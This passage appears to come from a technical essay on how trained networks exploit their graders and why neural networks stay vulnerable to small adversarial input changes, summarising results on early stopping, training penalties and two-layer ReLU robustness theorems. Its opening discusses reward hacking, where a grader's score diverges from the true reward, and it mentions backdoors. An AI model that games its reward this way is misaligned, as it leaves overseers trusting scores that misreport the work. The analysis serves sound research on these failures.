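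Early stopping can also hide exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which the grader's score and the true reward diverged only after about 250 or 450 steps, so an engineer who stopped earlier would have seen no problem. But early stopping does not remove the need for a penalty that restrains training. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model to follow instructions and applied the same early-stopping rule to every run. The model beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with a gradient penalty.

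Coupling therefore makes exploits that work on many inputs easier to find and quicker to learn than exploits that work on only one. Learning an isolated exploit may also damage the network's outputs on other inputs, but networks can still learn one if they receive the reward often enough, as memorised text and backdoors show.

### Why a trained network remains easy to attack

Even if coupling kept all isolated exploits out of training, the trained network could still be vulnerable to input attacks, which depend on how the output changes with the input rather than with the weights. Proofs for two-layer networks illustrate this difference.

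*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, by Wang, Ullah and colleagues, studies the kernel regime. It uses the same ReLU network with one hidden layer as He and Su, with the output divided by $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. The inputs have length 1, and the sign of the output is the predicted class. After training, each neuron's weights must lie within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ of their random starting point. The paper proves that, for any given input, a single step of length of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ along the input gradient flips the predicted class with high probability, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

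A small change to the input can flip the sign of the output because the output stays near a fixed size while its gradient with respect to the input has a length of order $\sqrt{d}$. If the output is 1 and the gradient has length 100, moving the input by slightly more than 0.01 is enough to change the sign. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same effect in linear models, where many small changes add up. The result holds for all weights close enough to the initial ones, whatever the training method, so training on attacked inputs cannot help unless it moves the weights further.

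The theorem requires the network's width $m$ to be at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$. If that constant is 1, a width can meet both limits only when $d$ is above about three million. This is far more than in the image sets used for most such experiments, so the theorem's direct application is limited. However, in the same paper's experiments, perturbations of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ also fooled trained two-layer networks of practical size. Networks became more robust when their weights could move further from their initial values.

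Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, do not need the weights to stay near their starting point. They consider two-layer ReLU networks that learn to separate two classes by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The inputs have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and neither class is very small. The number of examples $n$ must also satisfy

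$$n \le \frac{d+1}{3\left(\max_{i\neq j}|x_i\cdot x_j|+1\right)}$$

They first construct a robust network for such data. Each example has its own neuron, with a threshold high enough that the other examples do not activate it. Changing the network's classification of any training example then requires a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, comparable to the length of the input itself.

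They then prove that gradient descent ends up elsewhere. Once it classifies all the examples well enough, the direction of the weights approaches a solution that satisfies the conditions for separating the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. Every such solution is vulnerable to the perturbation

$$z = \alpha\sum_i y_i x_i$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the class and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Subtracting $z$ from any training example in the positive class, or adding it to any in the negative class, flips the prediction. Its length is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ when the classes are balanced. With 10,000 dimensions and 3,333 perpendicular examples, this is about 1.7 times a constant, while the inputs have length 100 and the robust network withstands perturbations of up to 25.

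The limit on the number of examples is strict, and photographs of the same object are far from perpendicular. An extension of the theorem allows larger datasets if few examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, the same perturbation also flipped almost all the labels in datasets with many more examples than dimensions. Both this theorem and the one for the kernel regime are about changes of class, so they do not prove that the outputs become extreme.

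In the robust network, no neuron is active on more than one training example, so the tangent kernel between any two training examples is zero. Robustness on these data therefore does not require coupling between examples. Gradient descent instead reaches a network that misclassifies every training example when a single perturbation is added or subtracted, depending on the example's class.
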